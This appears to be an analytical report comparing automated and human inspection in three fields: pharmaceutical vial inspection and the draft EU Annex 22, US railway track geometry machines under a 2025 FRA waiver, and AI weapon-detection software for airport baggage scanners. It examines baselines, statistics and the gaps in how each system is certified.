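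A good result for the machine alone may also be a poor guide to how well the whole inspection process works. Bioprocess Online (2025) describes two antibody drugs with a small amount of liquid in a large vial, which prevented the machine's usual particle detectors from working. The manufacturer switched to sensitive cameras, but these also picked up flaws in the glass, so people re-inspected the vials that the machine had rejected. This process removes a defective vial only if the machine and the person both reject it. At the rates in the table, and if the two judge each vial independently, it removes about 75% of defective vials on average, compared with 85% for people alone. Posset and colleagues advise against re-inspecting rejected containers, except for unclear cases in the grey channel.

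### When human judgement is the reference answer

The Knapp test provides the measured human baseline that bridge inspection long lacked, but it also makes human judgement the reference answer. If people reject a vial with a tiny glass splinter 4% of the time, the vial goes into the acceptance zone, and a machine that always finds the splinter gets the same score as one that never does. The manufacturer knows that the vial is defective because it put the splinter there, but the test doesn't use this knowledge.

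*Automated Visual Inspection*, a commentary on false rejects, explains that machines can recognise much smaller particles than people can. Because human inspection remains the gold standard, vials rejected for such particles count as false rejects, which can make a more sensitive machine look worse than human inspectors. A manufacturer has a financial reason to reduce the machine's sensitivity until these rejects stop, and doing so need not lower the machine's Knapp score. Reducing sensitivity is defensible if particles too small for people to see are harmless, but the Knapp test cannot establish that.

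Some published tests rely even more heavily on human judgement. *Intelligent Foreign Particle Inspection Machine for Injection Liquid Examination* (2009) reports that a machine using an early kind of neural network detected 111 of 112 defective bottles (about 99.1%). Skilled workers had chosen these bottles because the bottles contained typical particles. The result shows that the machine agreed with people about defects they had already found, but not how many other defects both would miss.

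Checks during normal production have a similar weakness. Posset and colleagues recommend running a small kit through the machine before and after each batch, but this kit may contain only obvious defects, such as large particles and cracked or empty containers. It can reveal a broken camera, but probably not a gradual loss of sensitivity to fibres. People also inspect a random sample of the vials that the machine has accepted. This can catch defects that people see and the machine does not, like the one in vial J, but hardly any that neither can see. Running the batch through the same machine again helps little, because it is likely to miss the same defects.

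A better reference answer is available for some defects. When a drug is too cloudy to see through, Posset and colleagues recommend opening a sample of containers, filtering the contents and examining the filter under a microscope for particles larger than 100 micrometres (0.1 mm). An auditor could do the same with clear vials that the machine had accepted. The test destroys the vials, and finding a rare defect would take many of them, but the result would not depend on what an inspector can see through the glass.

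### A hospital machine and a liquor line

Jambon and colleagues compared people with an automated machine at a hospital pharmacy in Lyon. Three technicians inspected 16 vials of water, once by hand and once with semi-automated equipment, and made no mistakes in 96 inspections. The automated machine inspected each vial 30 times and was right 78% of the time for 50 mL vials and 25% of the time for 10 mL vials.

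The machine always detected 600 µm glass particles in the larger vial but never in the smaller one. Jambon and colleagues point to the shape of the container and to whether spinning lifts the particles into the liquid while the camera is recording. Either would be a problem with what the camera can capture, which better image software could not fix. A Knapp test on the larger vials alone would not have revealed it.

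The machine missed the two fibre samples 43% and 70% of the time in the larger vials, and 83% and 90% in the smaller ones. Across all defects, it found 124 out of 300, or 41%. The abstract gives 28%, but this matches the results for fibres alone. The machine also rejected sound vials about a third of the time.

The human score of 100% is also somewhat suspect. The technicians had trained on the collection that supplied the test vials, so they may have remembered some of them. More than half of the test vials were defective, far above the 10% that Posset and colleagues describe as usual. These problems could have inflated the human score, but they cannot explain why the machine missed every large glass particle in the smaller vials.

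*HOG-SVM Impurity Detection Method for Chinese Liquor (Baijiu)* describes a Knapp–Kushner test outside medicine, with six workers and 600 bottles of liquor. The machine used a trained classifier and image features chosen by its designers. It took about 0.5 seconds per bottle in a separate speed test, compared with 3.2 seconds for the workers. At least half the bottles in each batch contained impurities, which again can encourage people to reject too readily. The workers also spent only about a third of the time that Posset and colleagues recommend for a vial. That pace may be normal for liquor, but hurried inspection makes the human baseline easier to beat.

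None of these three machines used deep learning, in which a network with many layers learns its own image features. An auditor therefore cannot use their scores to predict how a deep-learning inspector would perform, and its manufacturer would need to test it on its own vials.

### What Annex 22 asks

In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international group of medicines regulators, opened a consultation on *Annex 22*, a draft set of rules for machine-learning models used in drug manufacturing. The draft covers models used in tasks that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, and vial inspection clearly fits that description.

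Under the draft, the manufacturer must describe the model's intended use in detail, including common and rare variations in the input. Where applicable, the manufacturer divides the input into subgroups, for instance by equipment or by type and severity of defect. An expert in the process sets the acceptance criteria before testing begins, and these must require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces.

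That last rule requires a measured baseline. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate. Vial inspection is better prepared because the Knapp test already provides a figure. But this figure covers only vials that people reject at least 70% of the time, so it overstates how well they detect defective vials in general. The draft also allows different criteria for different subgroups without saying that the "no decrease" rule applies to each one, so a manufacturer could still pass a machine that misses fibres if its average across subgroups is good enough.

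The requirements for test data are stricter. Developers must not use the test data in training, and staff who have had access to them should stay out of development or, if that is impossible, work alongside a colleague who has not. The separation also applies to physical objects, so a manufacturer generally cannot train a model on images of a vial and then use the same vial in the final test. Labels must be very accurate, which may require several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. Equipment and laboratory tests could make the labels independent of human eyesight. The draft advises against generated test data and requires a full justification for using them, whereas ENIQ accepts simulated flaws if the developers disclose them.

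The draft excludes models that continue to learn during use, models that may give different outputs for identical inputs, and generative AI, including large language models, and says manufacturers should not use any of these in critical applications. It allows a frozen neural network that sorts camera images. But the inspection machine never photographs a spinning vial in quite the same way twice, so its rejection rate for a given vial can still be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the manufacturer still needs to run the vial through repeatedly to measure that rate.

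After approval, the manufacturer must consider retesting whenever it changes the model, the system, the process or the physical objects being inspected, and must justify any decision not to retest. Switching from 50 mL to 10 mL vials would be one such change. The draft also permits lighter testing when a person makes the final decision, provided the manufacturer monitors that person's training and consistency.

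Checking outputs one at a time may miss a pattern of errors. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems. It had never trained on data from one packaging site and rated every problem there as medium or low, although some should have been high. Quality staff had approved each rating, and reviewers noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of results by site.

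Annex 22 has no final text yet. In February, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported that the draft had received about 1,300 comments and that it expected to publish the final version by the end of the year. By June, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on data and AI gave the date as early 2027. In November 2026, Bhandari's column still described the annex as a consultation draft.

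The annex's exclusion of adaptive and probabilistic models is the part most likely to change. At its *Good manufacturing practice* workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, EMA asked experts how the annex could accommodate these models, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits regardless of safeguards. If the final text admits adaptive models, manufacturers will need to decide how much an automated vial inspector can learn after a Knapp test before it needs another.

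## Railway track inspection in the United States: field comparison with inspectors

Most of the evidence about automated track inspection comes from the field, where railroads send a measuring machine and human inspectors over the same lines, then compare what each finds and how often trains derail. Nobody plants defects on a working main line to test a machine, whereas a drug maker can put a vial with a known particle through one 50 times. Since March 2026, several of the largest American railroads have also begun replacing one of their two weekly human inspections with monthly machine runs, under a waiver from the national safety regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA).

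### What each inspection can find

A track geometry machine measures the shape of the track: the distance between the rails (gauge), how straight they are (alignment), the difference in height between them (crosslevel), how quickly that difference changes (warp) and how level they are along their length (profile). Its optical and inertial sensors are mounted on a rail car or locomotive, often in an ordinary freight train with nobody on board to run them.

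FRA's *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024), a proposed rule, sets out design standards for these systems. A system would have to take a reading at least every two feet, and repeated runs at the same place and speed would have to agree to within an eighth of an inch. It would measure close to a loaded wheel, so that the readings show the track's shape under the weight of a train.

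Software compares each reading with the limit for that class of track. The class sets the speed limit, and slower classes allow rougher track, so a dip that breaks the rules on 60 mph track may comply on 40 mph track. This comparison does not need a learned model, so an auditor does not have to interpret a neural network.

A human inspector walks the line or drives along it in a truck fitted with rail wheels. According to FRA's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs*, a report to Congress on the early trials, an inspector in a truck easily notices large geometry errors but needs hand tools to confirm small ones. Even an inspector on foot with good tools can usually measure only to within an eighth of an inch, while a machine measures gauge to within 0.04 inches. But an inspector can see a cracked joint, a rotten tie, a missing fastener, a blocked drain or a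 washed-out bank, none of which a geometry machine is designed to detect.

Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety* (2025), a think tank's comment supporting the waiver, gives industry figures from lines where six railroads tried the machines. Before the trials, inspectors on those lines recorded 422 geometry defects and 10,645 other defects. Between 60% and 80% of the non-geometry defects were in special trackwork that the machines cannot inspect, such as turnouts, where one track branches from another.

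BMWED, the union of track maintenance workers, says that machines can detect only 26% of track defects. This seems to be a 26% share of defect types. *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025), a statement from TTD, a federation of transport unions, says that visual inspections cover 23 types. FRA's limits for the machines use six measures, and six is 26% of 23. In the industry's own figures, track geometry, which the machines measure, made up less than 4% of what inspectors found, so the union could have made a stronger claim by counting defects found instead of types. Neither percentage shows how likely each defect is to derail a train.

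People also miss things that a geometry machine might catch. A commuter train derailed outside Toronto's Union Station in February 2026 after screws across nine consecutive ties had come loose, gone missing or degraded, and the rail had shifted by about 3.5 cm. CityNews' *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (2026) reports that the operator's investigation found visual inspection could not reliably show how firmly the screws held. The operator measured geometry only once a year, and the screws failed between two measurements. More frequent measurements might have caught the shift, but only if it was gradual.

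### From test programmes to a national waiver

FRA approved the first test programme in September 2018, on BNSF lines in Nebraska, South Dakota and Wyoming, and five other large railroads followed. Each planned to add machine runs in phases while reducing human inspections, as long as it kept meeting safety targets. According to FRA's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023), no railroad kept to its timetable, and the programmes ran for 18 to 32 months. CSX never tried fewer than two visual inspections a week.

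In January 2021 FRA gave BNSF a waiver to continue on its test lines and on its route between Chicago and Los Angeles. It refused a similar request from Norfolk Southern in 2022 and ended the remaining test programmes. An advisory group that included railroads and unions met 11 times to review the results but could not agree on a recommendation. In 2023 FRA told Congress that visual inspections were necessary because no combination of available technologies could detect every defect covered by its track standards. In 2024 it proposed a rule that would have required machine runs three times a year in addition to human inspections, for which it said the machines were no substitute.

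The Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade group, then asked for a national waiver to cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month. The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* reports the railroads' argument that safety had improved in tests by BNSF and Norfolk Southern even with such a cut. On 5 December 2025, FRA (2025) allowed a cut to once a week. This had been the most common reduced frequency in the trials, and FRA wanted to see it "demonstrated widely" before going further.

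### What the waiver requires

The waiver lasts five years. Any railroad can use it after giving 30 days' notice and naming the lines, which it then cannot change for a year. The main conditions are:

- The machine tests all main track and sidings on those lines at least once a month. Crossovers and diverging routes are exempt.
- A qualified railroad employee reviews every reading that exceeds a limit and may reject it as an error. The rest count as defects.
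- The railroad must protect trains from a confirmed defect within 24 hours, or immediately if the defect is severe. A defect is severe if trains would have to slow by two or more track classes for the track to comply.
- Staff measure every defect on site and report the result.
- The machine may find no more than 2.0 defects and 0.1 severe defects per 100 miles tested, averaged over a group of lines that the railroad proposes.
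- If a group exceeds either limit, its lines return to the normal inspection schedule the following week and stay on it until the figures recover.
- Each month the railroad reports its test miles, machine and human finds, missed inspections and derailments. FRA undertakes to publish the reports with its own analysis.

Several of these conditions are stricter than those AAR proposed, which would have allowed 72 hours to deal with ordinary defects and 48 for severe ones, and would have let a railroad miss the targets for two months in a row before restoring inspections. However, the 24 hours start only when the employee has confirmed the defect. FRA requires this review to be prompt but sets no deadline for it, whereas its 2024 proposal would have required action within an hour of the machine passing over the defect.

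A more serious weakness is that both limits concern track geometry, which the machine measures, while the waiver halves the visual inspections that find other defects. BNSF's earlier waiver also included a measure of how many defects its visual inspections found. Under the national waiver, a railroad reports these defects, but the second weekly inspection does not automatically resume, however many broken fasteners inspectors find. FRA can still pause or withdraw the waiver if it has safety concerns.

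The effect of halving inspections can be estimated. If inspections take place every *T* days, and each has a probability *d* of finding a certain defect, then a defect that appears at a random moment stays in the track for an average of *T*(1/*d* − 1/2) days before anyone finds it. With invented values of *d*, the formula gives these waits:

| Defect | Inspection | Chance of finding it each time | Average wait |
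|---|---|---|---|
| Loose fastener | Inspector, twice a week | 50% | 5 days |
| Loose fastener | Inspector, once a week | 50% | 10.5 days |
| Slightly wide gauge | Inspector, twice a week | 5% | 68 days |
| Slightly wide gauge | Machine, once a month | 95% | 17 days |

Halving the inspection frequency doubles the wait, whatever the value of *d*. The formula assumes that inspections are independent. An inspector who cannot see a defect from the truck on Monday will probably miss it again a week later, so the real wait is longer than calculated.

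AAR's *How Autonomous Track Inspection Improves Freight Rail Safety* claims that the machines detect track defects "earlier and more accurately". This is plausible for geometry defects. But the waiver delays detection of defects that only a person can see, unless inspectors use the time they save to look more carefully.

### Eleven derailments against three

The industry's main evidence compares the trial lines before and during the trials. Reason Foundation cites an analysis by MxV Rail, AAR's research subsidiary, in which defects fell from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles of inspected track, a drop of 92%. Reportable main-track derailments caused by track problems fell from 11 a year to three.

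Much of the large fall in defects probably reflects better track, because railroads repaired what the machines kept finding. But part of it could come from running the machines more often. If defects develop at a steady rate and the railroad repairs all of them after each run, running the machine three times as often would cut the number found per mile tested to a third, even though just as many new defects would develop each month. A machine that gradually became less sensitive would also report fewer defects. The number of defects found per mile therefore cannot measure how many the machine misses.

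Derailments are a better measure because they do not depend on the machine, but there were very few of them. Suppose that the two periods had equal exposure, meaning the same amount of traffic over the same track for the same time. If the trials made no difference, each of the 14 derailments was equally likely to fall in either period. The chance that three or fewer fell in the second is

(1 + 14 + 91 + 364) / 2¹⁴ = 470 / 16,384 ≈ 2.9%

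A two-sided test, which also counts equally uneven results in the other direction, doubles the *p*-value to about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 95% to a rise of about 3%. The result suggests an improvement, but it is weak evidence on which to base a national policy.

Reason Foundation gives no track mileage or traffic for either period, so exposure may not have been equal. It calls the figures annual but describes the three later derailments individually, which suggests the figures are totals for each period. The fall is more impressive than it looks if the trial period was longer than the earlier one, and less impressive if it was shorter or had lighter traffic. Track-caused derailments were also falling nationally, from 695 in 2011 to 382 in 2020, or about 6% a year. If the two periods were two years apart and the trial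 lines merely followed this trend, the 2.9% would rise to about 5%.

According to Reason Foundation, none of the three derailments involved a defect of the kind the machines look for. Two happened while people were still inspecting twice a week, and the third while testing was inactive. This is a fair defence against the charge that reduced inspections caused the derailments, but it also means that the trial period included time with full human inspection. FRA says that several railroads never went below the required inspection frequency. The fall from 11 derailments to three therefore combines the benefit of adding a machine with any harm from reducing human inspections, and the waiver's opponents object only to the reduction.

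In 2021, during the trials, inspectors themselves recorded 238 geometry defects, down 44%, and 14,831 other defects, up 39%. Reason Foundation sees this as evidence that the machines free inspectors to concentrate on what they do best. The increase could also mean that more defects were building up in the track, or that inspectors were recording them more thoroughly. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor would need to know how long each defect had been there, or at least how severe it was, when inspectors found it.

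A moderate loss of safety on the waiver lines could go unnoticed in derailment statistics for years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise at the usual significance threshold, a comparison of two equal periods needs roughly 430 derailments in the first and 520 in the second. Each of these numbers is higher than the 382 track-caused derailments that the whole country reported in 2020.

### Sixty machine finds on CSX

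Defects are far more common than derailments, so each month's inspections provide more data. CSX gave FRA figures for April 2026, before it reduced any inspections under the waiver. BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) reports them as follows:

| | Machines | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Miles covered | 26,730 | 56,989 |
| Geometry defects | 60 | 0 |
| Other defects | Not measured | 252 |
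| Defects per 100 miles | 0.22 | 0.44 |

BMWED says that AAR has claimed machines find 200 defects for every one found by a visual inspector, and replies that people find several times more defects than machines do. The CSX figures could support either side. Machines found 60 geometry defects and inspectors found none, but inspectors found about four times as many defects overall. Neither ratio measures how well one method would replace the other, because the two methods found completely different defects on CSX.

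The division between what inspectors and machines found was less clear in BNSF's baseline data, as BMWED reports them. Inspectors found 7,142 defects, including 156 in geometry, of which at least 42 were severe. The machines found 719 defects, but only 10 severe ones. Inspectors thus found at least four times as many severe defects, which is surprising if machines are much better at measuring geometry.

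The machine may not have been at fault. The inspectors may have found these defects in turnouts, on crossovers or in places where the machine had not yet run, or the track may have moved after the machine's last pass. BMWED says that inspectors on BNSF and Union Pacific found defects days or weeks after a machine had covered the same line. A miss is much more likely when the gap is one day than when it is weeks, because a new defect has less time to develop.

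An auditor could settle many of these cases by looking up the machine's last reading at each place where a person found a geometry defect. If the reading was over the limit, the sensor worked and the failure came later, in the software or the employee's review. If the reading showed sound track the day before, the sensor probably missed the defect. If inspectors found 100 geometry defects on track that the machine had just measured, and the machine had flagged 80 of them, its detection probability would be about 80% for geometry defects that people notice. This would not measure how well it detects smaller ones.

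A field comparison with inspectors needs the underlying measurements. BMWED says BNSF and Union Pacific supplied mostly movement logs and lists of exceptions, although the waiver calls for all machine inspection records from the month before a railroad gives notice. CSX also blacked out its timetables and track charts as proprietary. The union opposes the waiver and has an interest in finding gaps, but an outsider could check this complaint by opening the files.

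When CSX staff measured the machine's reported defects on site, they could not confirm about 20 out of 60. Some may have been false alarms. Others may have been real defects that appear only under load, since the machine measures track beside a heavy wheel and a person with a gauge bar measures empty track. The inspector's reading is a poor reference answer if the machine measures more precisely and under more realistic conditions.

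The waiver requires staff to verify only the places that the machine flagged. Nobody has to measure a random sample of the track it passed as sound, so the monthly reports can show its false alarms but few of its misses. Cronin and Vickers' screening programme had the same gap, since most patients with normal scans never had a biopsy. Inspectors still cross the cleared track every week, but on CSX they found no geometry defects in 56,989 miles, so when they report none, that is weak evidence that the machine missed nothing.

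FRA could make a better check with its own geometry cars. FRA (2024) counted 8,452 exceptions in 188,146 miles that year through November, or about 4.5 per 100 miles, which is 20 times CSX's rate. The two figures come from different track, and FRA may count exceptions differently, so the gap does not prove that CSX's machines miss anything. A fair test would run FRA's car over the same line within a few days of the railroad's machine and compare the results at each location. The waiver allows this but does not require it. Even then, both machines could miss the same defects, because both measure geometry and, at least in the test programmes, the railroads calibrated theirs by FRA's procedures.

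### Staying under the limit

CSX's machines found 60 defects in 26,730 miles, far below the limit of 2.0 per 100 miles. That number could rise almost ninefold, to 534 in a month, before CSX had to resume the second weekly inspection. The margin is even wider for severe defects, since the machines found one and the limit would allow 26.

Part of this room comes from how the waiver calculates the rate. The waiver covers 4,516 miles of track, so if all the April test miles were on those lines, CSX's machines covered them nearly six times. A single monthly pass would satisfy the waiver and allow only 90 defects. The extra passes improve safety by finding defects sooner, but they also raise the number of defects CSX may have before it exceeds the limit.

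CSX also put all 40 of its subdivisions, the named sections into which railroads divide their lines, into one reporting group. Suppose one subdivision of average size, about 113 track miles, deteriorates while the other 39 stay as they were in April. It could reach about 71 defects per 100 miles tested before the group's average reached the limit of 2.0. CSX would still have to deal with each defect within a day of confirming it, but people would continue to inspect that subdivision once a week despite clear evidence that its track was in poor condition. A run of severe defects could trigger the other limit first.

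Smaller groups make the limits much stricter. Union Pacific divided about 2,198 track miles into ten groups, or 220 miles each on average. The limit for severe defects is one per 1,000 miles tested, so a group of that size must be tested five times a month to be allowed even one. BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) reports that three Union Pacific routes exceeded this limit in the first month. This is a reason to look closely at those routes, but it does not show that Union Pacific's track is worse than CSX's. If Union Pacific had used a single group, the same defects might not have pushed the average over the limit, so the waiver gives railroads an incentive to choose larger groups, which reveal less about individual routes.

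A railroad could also lower the rate with temporary speed restrictions. The limits that define a defect depend on train speed, so slowing the trains can make the same bent track comply. FRA encourages this when the restriction stays in place until the repair, since slower trains are safer. It explicitly forbids railroads from slowing a whole line just before a machine run and lifting the restriction afterwards without doing any work.

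This would be hard to catch in the monthly reports. The reports list the speed class for every defect, including any earlier restriction, but track that complies because of a restriction has no defect and so no entry. Railroads must keep records of the repairs that justify lifting a restriction and produce them if FRA asks. An auditor could compare the dates of restrictions, machine runs and repairs to look for restrictions that began shortly before a run and ended soon after it with no repair in between.

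The railroad employee who reviews the readings can also lower the rate by rejecting readings as errors. Many rejections will be correct, since a gap in the rail at a turnout can look like a sudden change in gauge. FRA's 2024 proposal would have required a signed record of every change, with the original value and the reason. With such records, an auditor could recheck a sample of rejected readings and see whether rejections became more frequent as a group approached its limit.

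### What the first months have settled

Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026, and BNSF began using it on its southern lines on 5 April. BNSF's northern lines and CSX were due to follow in July. The union BMWED argues that the first month's data do not support the change. In its June letter to Congress, it counted about 3,573 defects found by people and 454 found by machines. The figures on its website for Union Pacific and BNSF's southern lines add up to only 3,170 and 247. The union may have counted different lines or dates, but the ratio of defects found by people to those found by machines is about 8 in the letter and 13 on the website, so neither set of totals is safe to quote without the original reports.

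The railroads reply that counting defects ignores how serious they are. Union Pacific's *What data shows about modern track inspections and rail safety* states that routine maintenance could safely deal with 96% of the defects that inspectors found on waiver routes. This is a reasonable objection to the union's totals, but the defects that machines find should also be judged by severity. The remaining 4% are the defects that could become dangerous if left in the track for another week.

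Another argument for the waiver is that inspectors are safer when they spend less time on the track. Reason Foundation reports that inspectors' time on the track fell by about a quarter in the trials once visual inspections dropped to once a week. BMWED answers that the first reports contain no approved measure of injuries. FRA made that measure optional, and CSX declined to provide any of the optional measures. Spending less time near trains very probably reduces the risk to inspectors, but nobody can yet compare the size of that benefit with the risk from defects that stay in the track longer.

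According to BMWED, BNSF reported more than 1,000 untested miles in the first month, and Union Pacific reported more than 100. Those miles did not get the monthly machine run that was supposed to make up for the lost inspection. BMWED also says on its website that FRA had to monitor the gaps to ensure that the railroads did not reduce visual inspections there.

The union also points to three derailments on Union Pacific's waiver lines in just over a month. The waiver requires railroads to report every derailment, even minor ones, while the industry's counts of 11 and three include only derailments costly enough to be normally reportable. Without their causes and a count of minor derailments on the same lines in earlier years, the union's three derailments do not show that anything has changed.

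Events near Altoona, Pennsylvania, show how easily such a count can mislead. Four trains derailed just west of the city in 2026, two of them after Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect there on 2 August. But the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports that the company said it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the machines only as a supplement. If so, fewer visual inspections cannot explain the later derailments, and an autumn without derailments on the same track would not have been evidence that inspections can safely be cut.

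Union Pacific, too, says it inspects more often than the waiver requires, and that its inspections covered over 29,000 track miles in June, up from over 17,000 in March. BMWED says it has confirmation that the company reduced visual inspections to once a week on its waiver lines. Both could be true if the extra inspections are concentrated on particular stretches. The monthly reports should resolve this, because the railroad must state in each one how far it has reduced visual inspections below the normal minimum.

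The bipartisan Secure Tracks Act would require two visual inspections a week by law, and Congress may pass it before all the evidence is available. FRA plans to evaluate the waiver after its first year and decide whether to permit even fewer inspections. Union Pacific's published summary stops in June, before CSX and Norfolk Southern started, so the evaluation will depend heavily on the monthly reports from July onwards. FRA has already said that if a railroad holds the waiver but keeps inspecting as before, its results cannot count as evidence that fewer inspections are safe.

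## Airport baggage screening: certification when someone is trying to get through

Airport screening, unlike track inspection, has to detect things that people deliberately hide. Passengers pack their own bags, much as an inspected state prepares its own missile bases, and a passenger with a weapon has every reason to pack carefully. European test centres therefore keep their test items and pass marks secret, and governments send undercover teams through working checkpoints with forbidden items. Both practices matter more now that software can clear a cabin bag without an officer looking at the image.

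### How the scanner and the software find a weapon

A computed tomography (CT) scanner sends X-rays through a bag from many angles. A computer combines the views into a three-dimensional image made of tiny cubes, each with a value for how strongly the material there absorbs X-rays. Officers can rotate this image on a screen to see the bag from any side.

Two kinds of software examine the image. Explosives detection mainly looks for suspicious materials, while automated prohibited items detection (APIDS) looks for the shapes of guns, knives and similar objects. CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), a survey of manufacturers by a Swiss research centre that also sells software to airports, found that APIDS products usually rely on neural networks. Training a network to recognise one type of item takes hundreds or thousands of images. The network scores each suspicious object, and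 the software draws a box around any that score above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the software would find more weapons but also stop more harmless bags.

The manufacturers that gave CASRA figures reported detection rates above 80% for almost every kind of item, and often above 90%, with false alarm rates between almost zero and 10%. Each company used its own test items, so CASRA treated the figures as rough estimates and did not compare products. Some companies told CASRA that they run no specific tests to verify the software after installing it at an airport.

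### What changes when officers see only alarms

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) still requires an officer to view every image from an ordinary X-ray machine. If the scanner has explosives detection, APIDS may analyse the image instead, and an officer must then resolve every alarm. A bag that triggers neither the explosives software nor APIDS can go straight to its owner without anyone having looked inside. The industry calls this alarm-only screening, or "image on alarm only". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) used a more direct name for this kind of software, "auto clear software".

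The idea is older in hold baggage. The *Toolkit on Human Factors and Technology* (2025) from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, notes that explosives detection already clears some hold bags without an officer seeing the image.

The effect of alarm-only screening on detection depends on what the software misses. Let *a* be the chance that the software flags an item, *r* the chance that the officer then stops the bag, and *u* the chance that an officer finds the item in an image without an alarm. If officers look at every image, the checkpoint stops the item with probability *ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*. If they look only at images with alarms, the probability is *ar*.

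Suppose that *r* is 95%, and that officers working without software find 70% of items. With software they find only 60% of those it has missed (*u*), because they search less carefully when there is no alarm. These invented values give the following detection probabilities:

| | Officer without software | Officer sees every image, with software | Alarm-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item the software usually flags (*a* = 90%) | 70% | 91.5% | 85.5% |
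| Item the software usually misses (*a* = 20%) | 70% | 67% | 19% |

Alarm-only screening is clearly better than an officer without software for the first item, but disastrous for the second. It would still pass a certification test that contained only items of the first kind.

### The European route to approval

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of 44 states, runs a common laboratory programme so that each country does not have to test every machine itself. Its members agreed on a list of threats and a single test method for each category of equipment. The EU has three performance standards for automated prohibited items detection systems (APIDS). The detailed requirements are confidential, but manufacturers can ask their national authority for access.

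According to ECAC's FAQ (2025), a manufacturer applies for a test, and ECAC assigns the test to a test centre based on capacity and a rotation principle. The manufacturer pays the centre but cannot simply choose a lenient one. The manufacturer's staff teach the testers to operate the equipment but must stay away during the test.

The centre starts with a small scoping test to see whether a full one is worth the expense. A manufacturer whose system falls short may try once to improve it. The main statistical test then determines whether the system meets the standard, and an exploratory test measures other properties that may matter at an airport. All the tests take place in a laboratory, so they don't show how the system performs at a busy checkpoint with tired staff.

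Afterwards, the testers discuss the results with the manufacturer, but they refer to the threats by code and provide nothing in writing. At least six members of ECAC's management group must endorse the report, including three from countries whose test centres take part. If the system passes, ECAC sends the report to its member states and adds the equipment to a public list. If it fails, ECAC sends the manufacturer a letter with the outcome.

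Trade news and company announcements often call this result "ECAC certification". ECAC rejects that description in *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* and leaves approval to each country's aviation security authority. In the EU, a pass also makes the product eligible for an "EU Stamp", which new equipment normally needs before installation.

Countries can add their own requirements to the EU's. When the Netherlands approved software from the manufacturer Smiths Detection in 2024, it had to meet the first EU standard and additional Dutch requirements, according to Passenger Terminal Today's *Netherlands approves Smiths Detection’s automated detection algorithm*. Outsiders cannot read either set of requirements, so they cannot tell whether the Dutch additions are minor or make the test much harder.

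### An approval for one version and its trays

The public list shows how narrow a pass is. On 28 July 2026, ECAC (2026) listed two APIDS products, both at Standard 1. One was version 41.11.0 of software from the company SeeTrue, for two named scanners and three trays, each with a part number. The other came from Smiths Detection, and its entry had grown since ECAC's April list:

| Smiths Detection | 10 April 2026 | 28 July 2026 |
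|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 6040 CTiX | 6040 CTiX and 6040 CTiX Model S |
| Algorithm version | 20-72-11 | 20-72-11 and 20-78-41 |
| Tray part numbers | 3 | 6 |
| Operating instructions | 95596016 | 95596016 |

ECAC lists trays because the scanner X-rays them along with the bag, and ECAC treats anything that could affect detection as part of the tested system. Italy's aviation authority, ENAC, tested two further types of tray with the Smiths software and found detection equivalent to that with a reference tray, according to Passenger Terminal Today's *Smiths Detection wins ENAC certification for APIDS on Hi-Scan 6040 CTiX*. Neither type is on ECAC's July list for this software, so airports outside Italy cannot assume they may use them.

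*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/111* (2020) requires stamped equipment to match the hardware and software versions described in an EU database. An outside auditor could record the versions and part numbers at a row of checkpoints and compare them with the official description. This takes some care because official lists can contain errors. ECAC's first APIDS list, from January 2026, gave the wrong part number for one of SeeTrue's trays, and ECAC corrected it in February.

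New scanner hardware needs a full test, but a change that supposedly leaves detection unaffected needs only a review, which may rest on the manufacturer's own evidence. For an earlier change to the Smiths scanner, a German test centre reviewed evidence supplied by the company, according to ECAC's letter *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)*. ECAC marked one of this year's updates to the Smiths entry as a change of this kind.

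The centre can test a new detection algorithm by running it on raw scans saved from an earlier full test. This is quick and allows a precise comparison, because the old and new versions process scans of the same bags. But the saved scans cannot include a weapon that appeared after the full test. A manufacturer that submits one version after another may also gradually fit its software to those scans, even if it receives only spoken feedback. The perfect score of the newer version of Box, the ultrasonic software, raised the same doubt.

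A pass has no expiry date of its own and lapses only when the standard does. EU countries may then use only equipment that meets a newer standard. A listed algorithm could therefore stay approved for years, even as people begin trying to carry different weapons.

CASRA found that no manufacturer planned to let its APIDS learn during operation. Almost no bag contains a weapon, so software that kept learning from everyday feedback might learn never to raise an alarm. Manufacturers instead planned to collect feedback, train a new version and have it recertified if necessary.

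The advertising is sometimes less careful. In July 2026, Maastricht Aachen Airport began using a hold baggage scanner with "self-learning algorithms" that can be trained further, according to Passenger Terminal Today's *Maastricht Aachen Airport becomes first in the world to operate AI-driven CT* (2026). Further training is compatible with approval of a particular version if the airport waits for each new version to pass before using it, so an auditor should ask whether it does.

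### Who still looks at what

Frankfurt Airport has installed APIDS on more than 50 CT scanners across all its terminals. Passenger Terminal Today reported in January 2026 that security staff there make the final decisions on items the software detects. This leaves open whether officers look at images of bags the software clears. Germany had also approved the Smiths software under its own requirements before the software appeared on ECAC's list in April.

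The approvals in April and July explicitly support alarm-only screening with the Smiths software. SeeTrue (2026) says that airports already use its software this way and have seen immediate efficiency gains, but its announcement names no airport and gives no figures.

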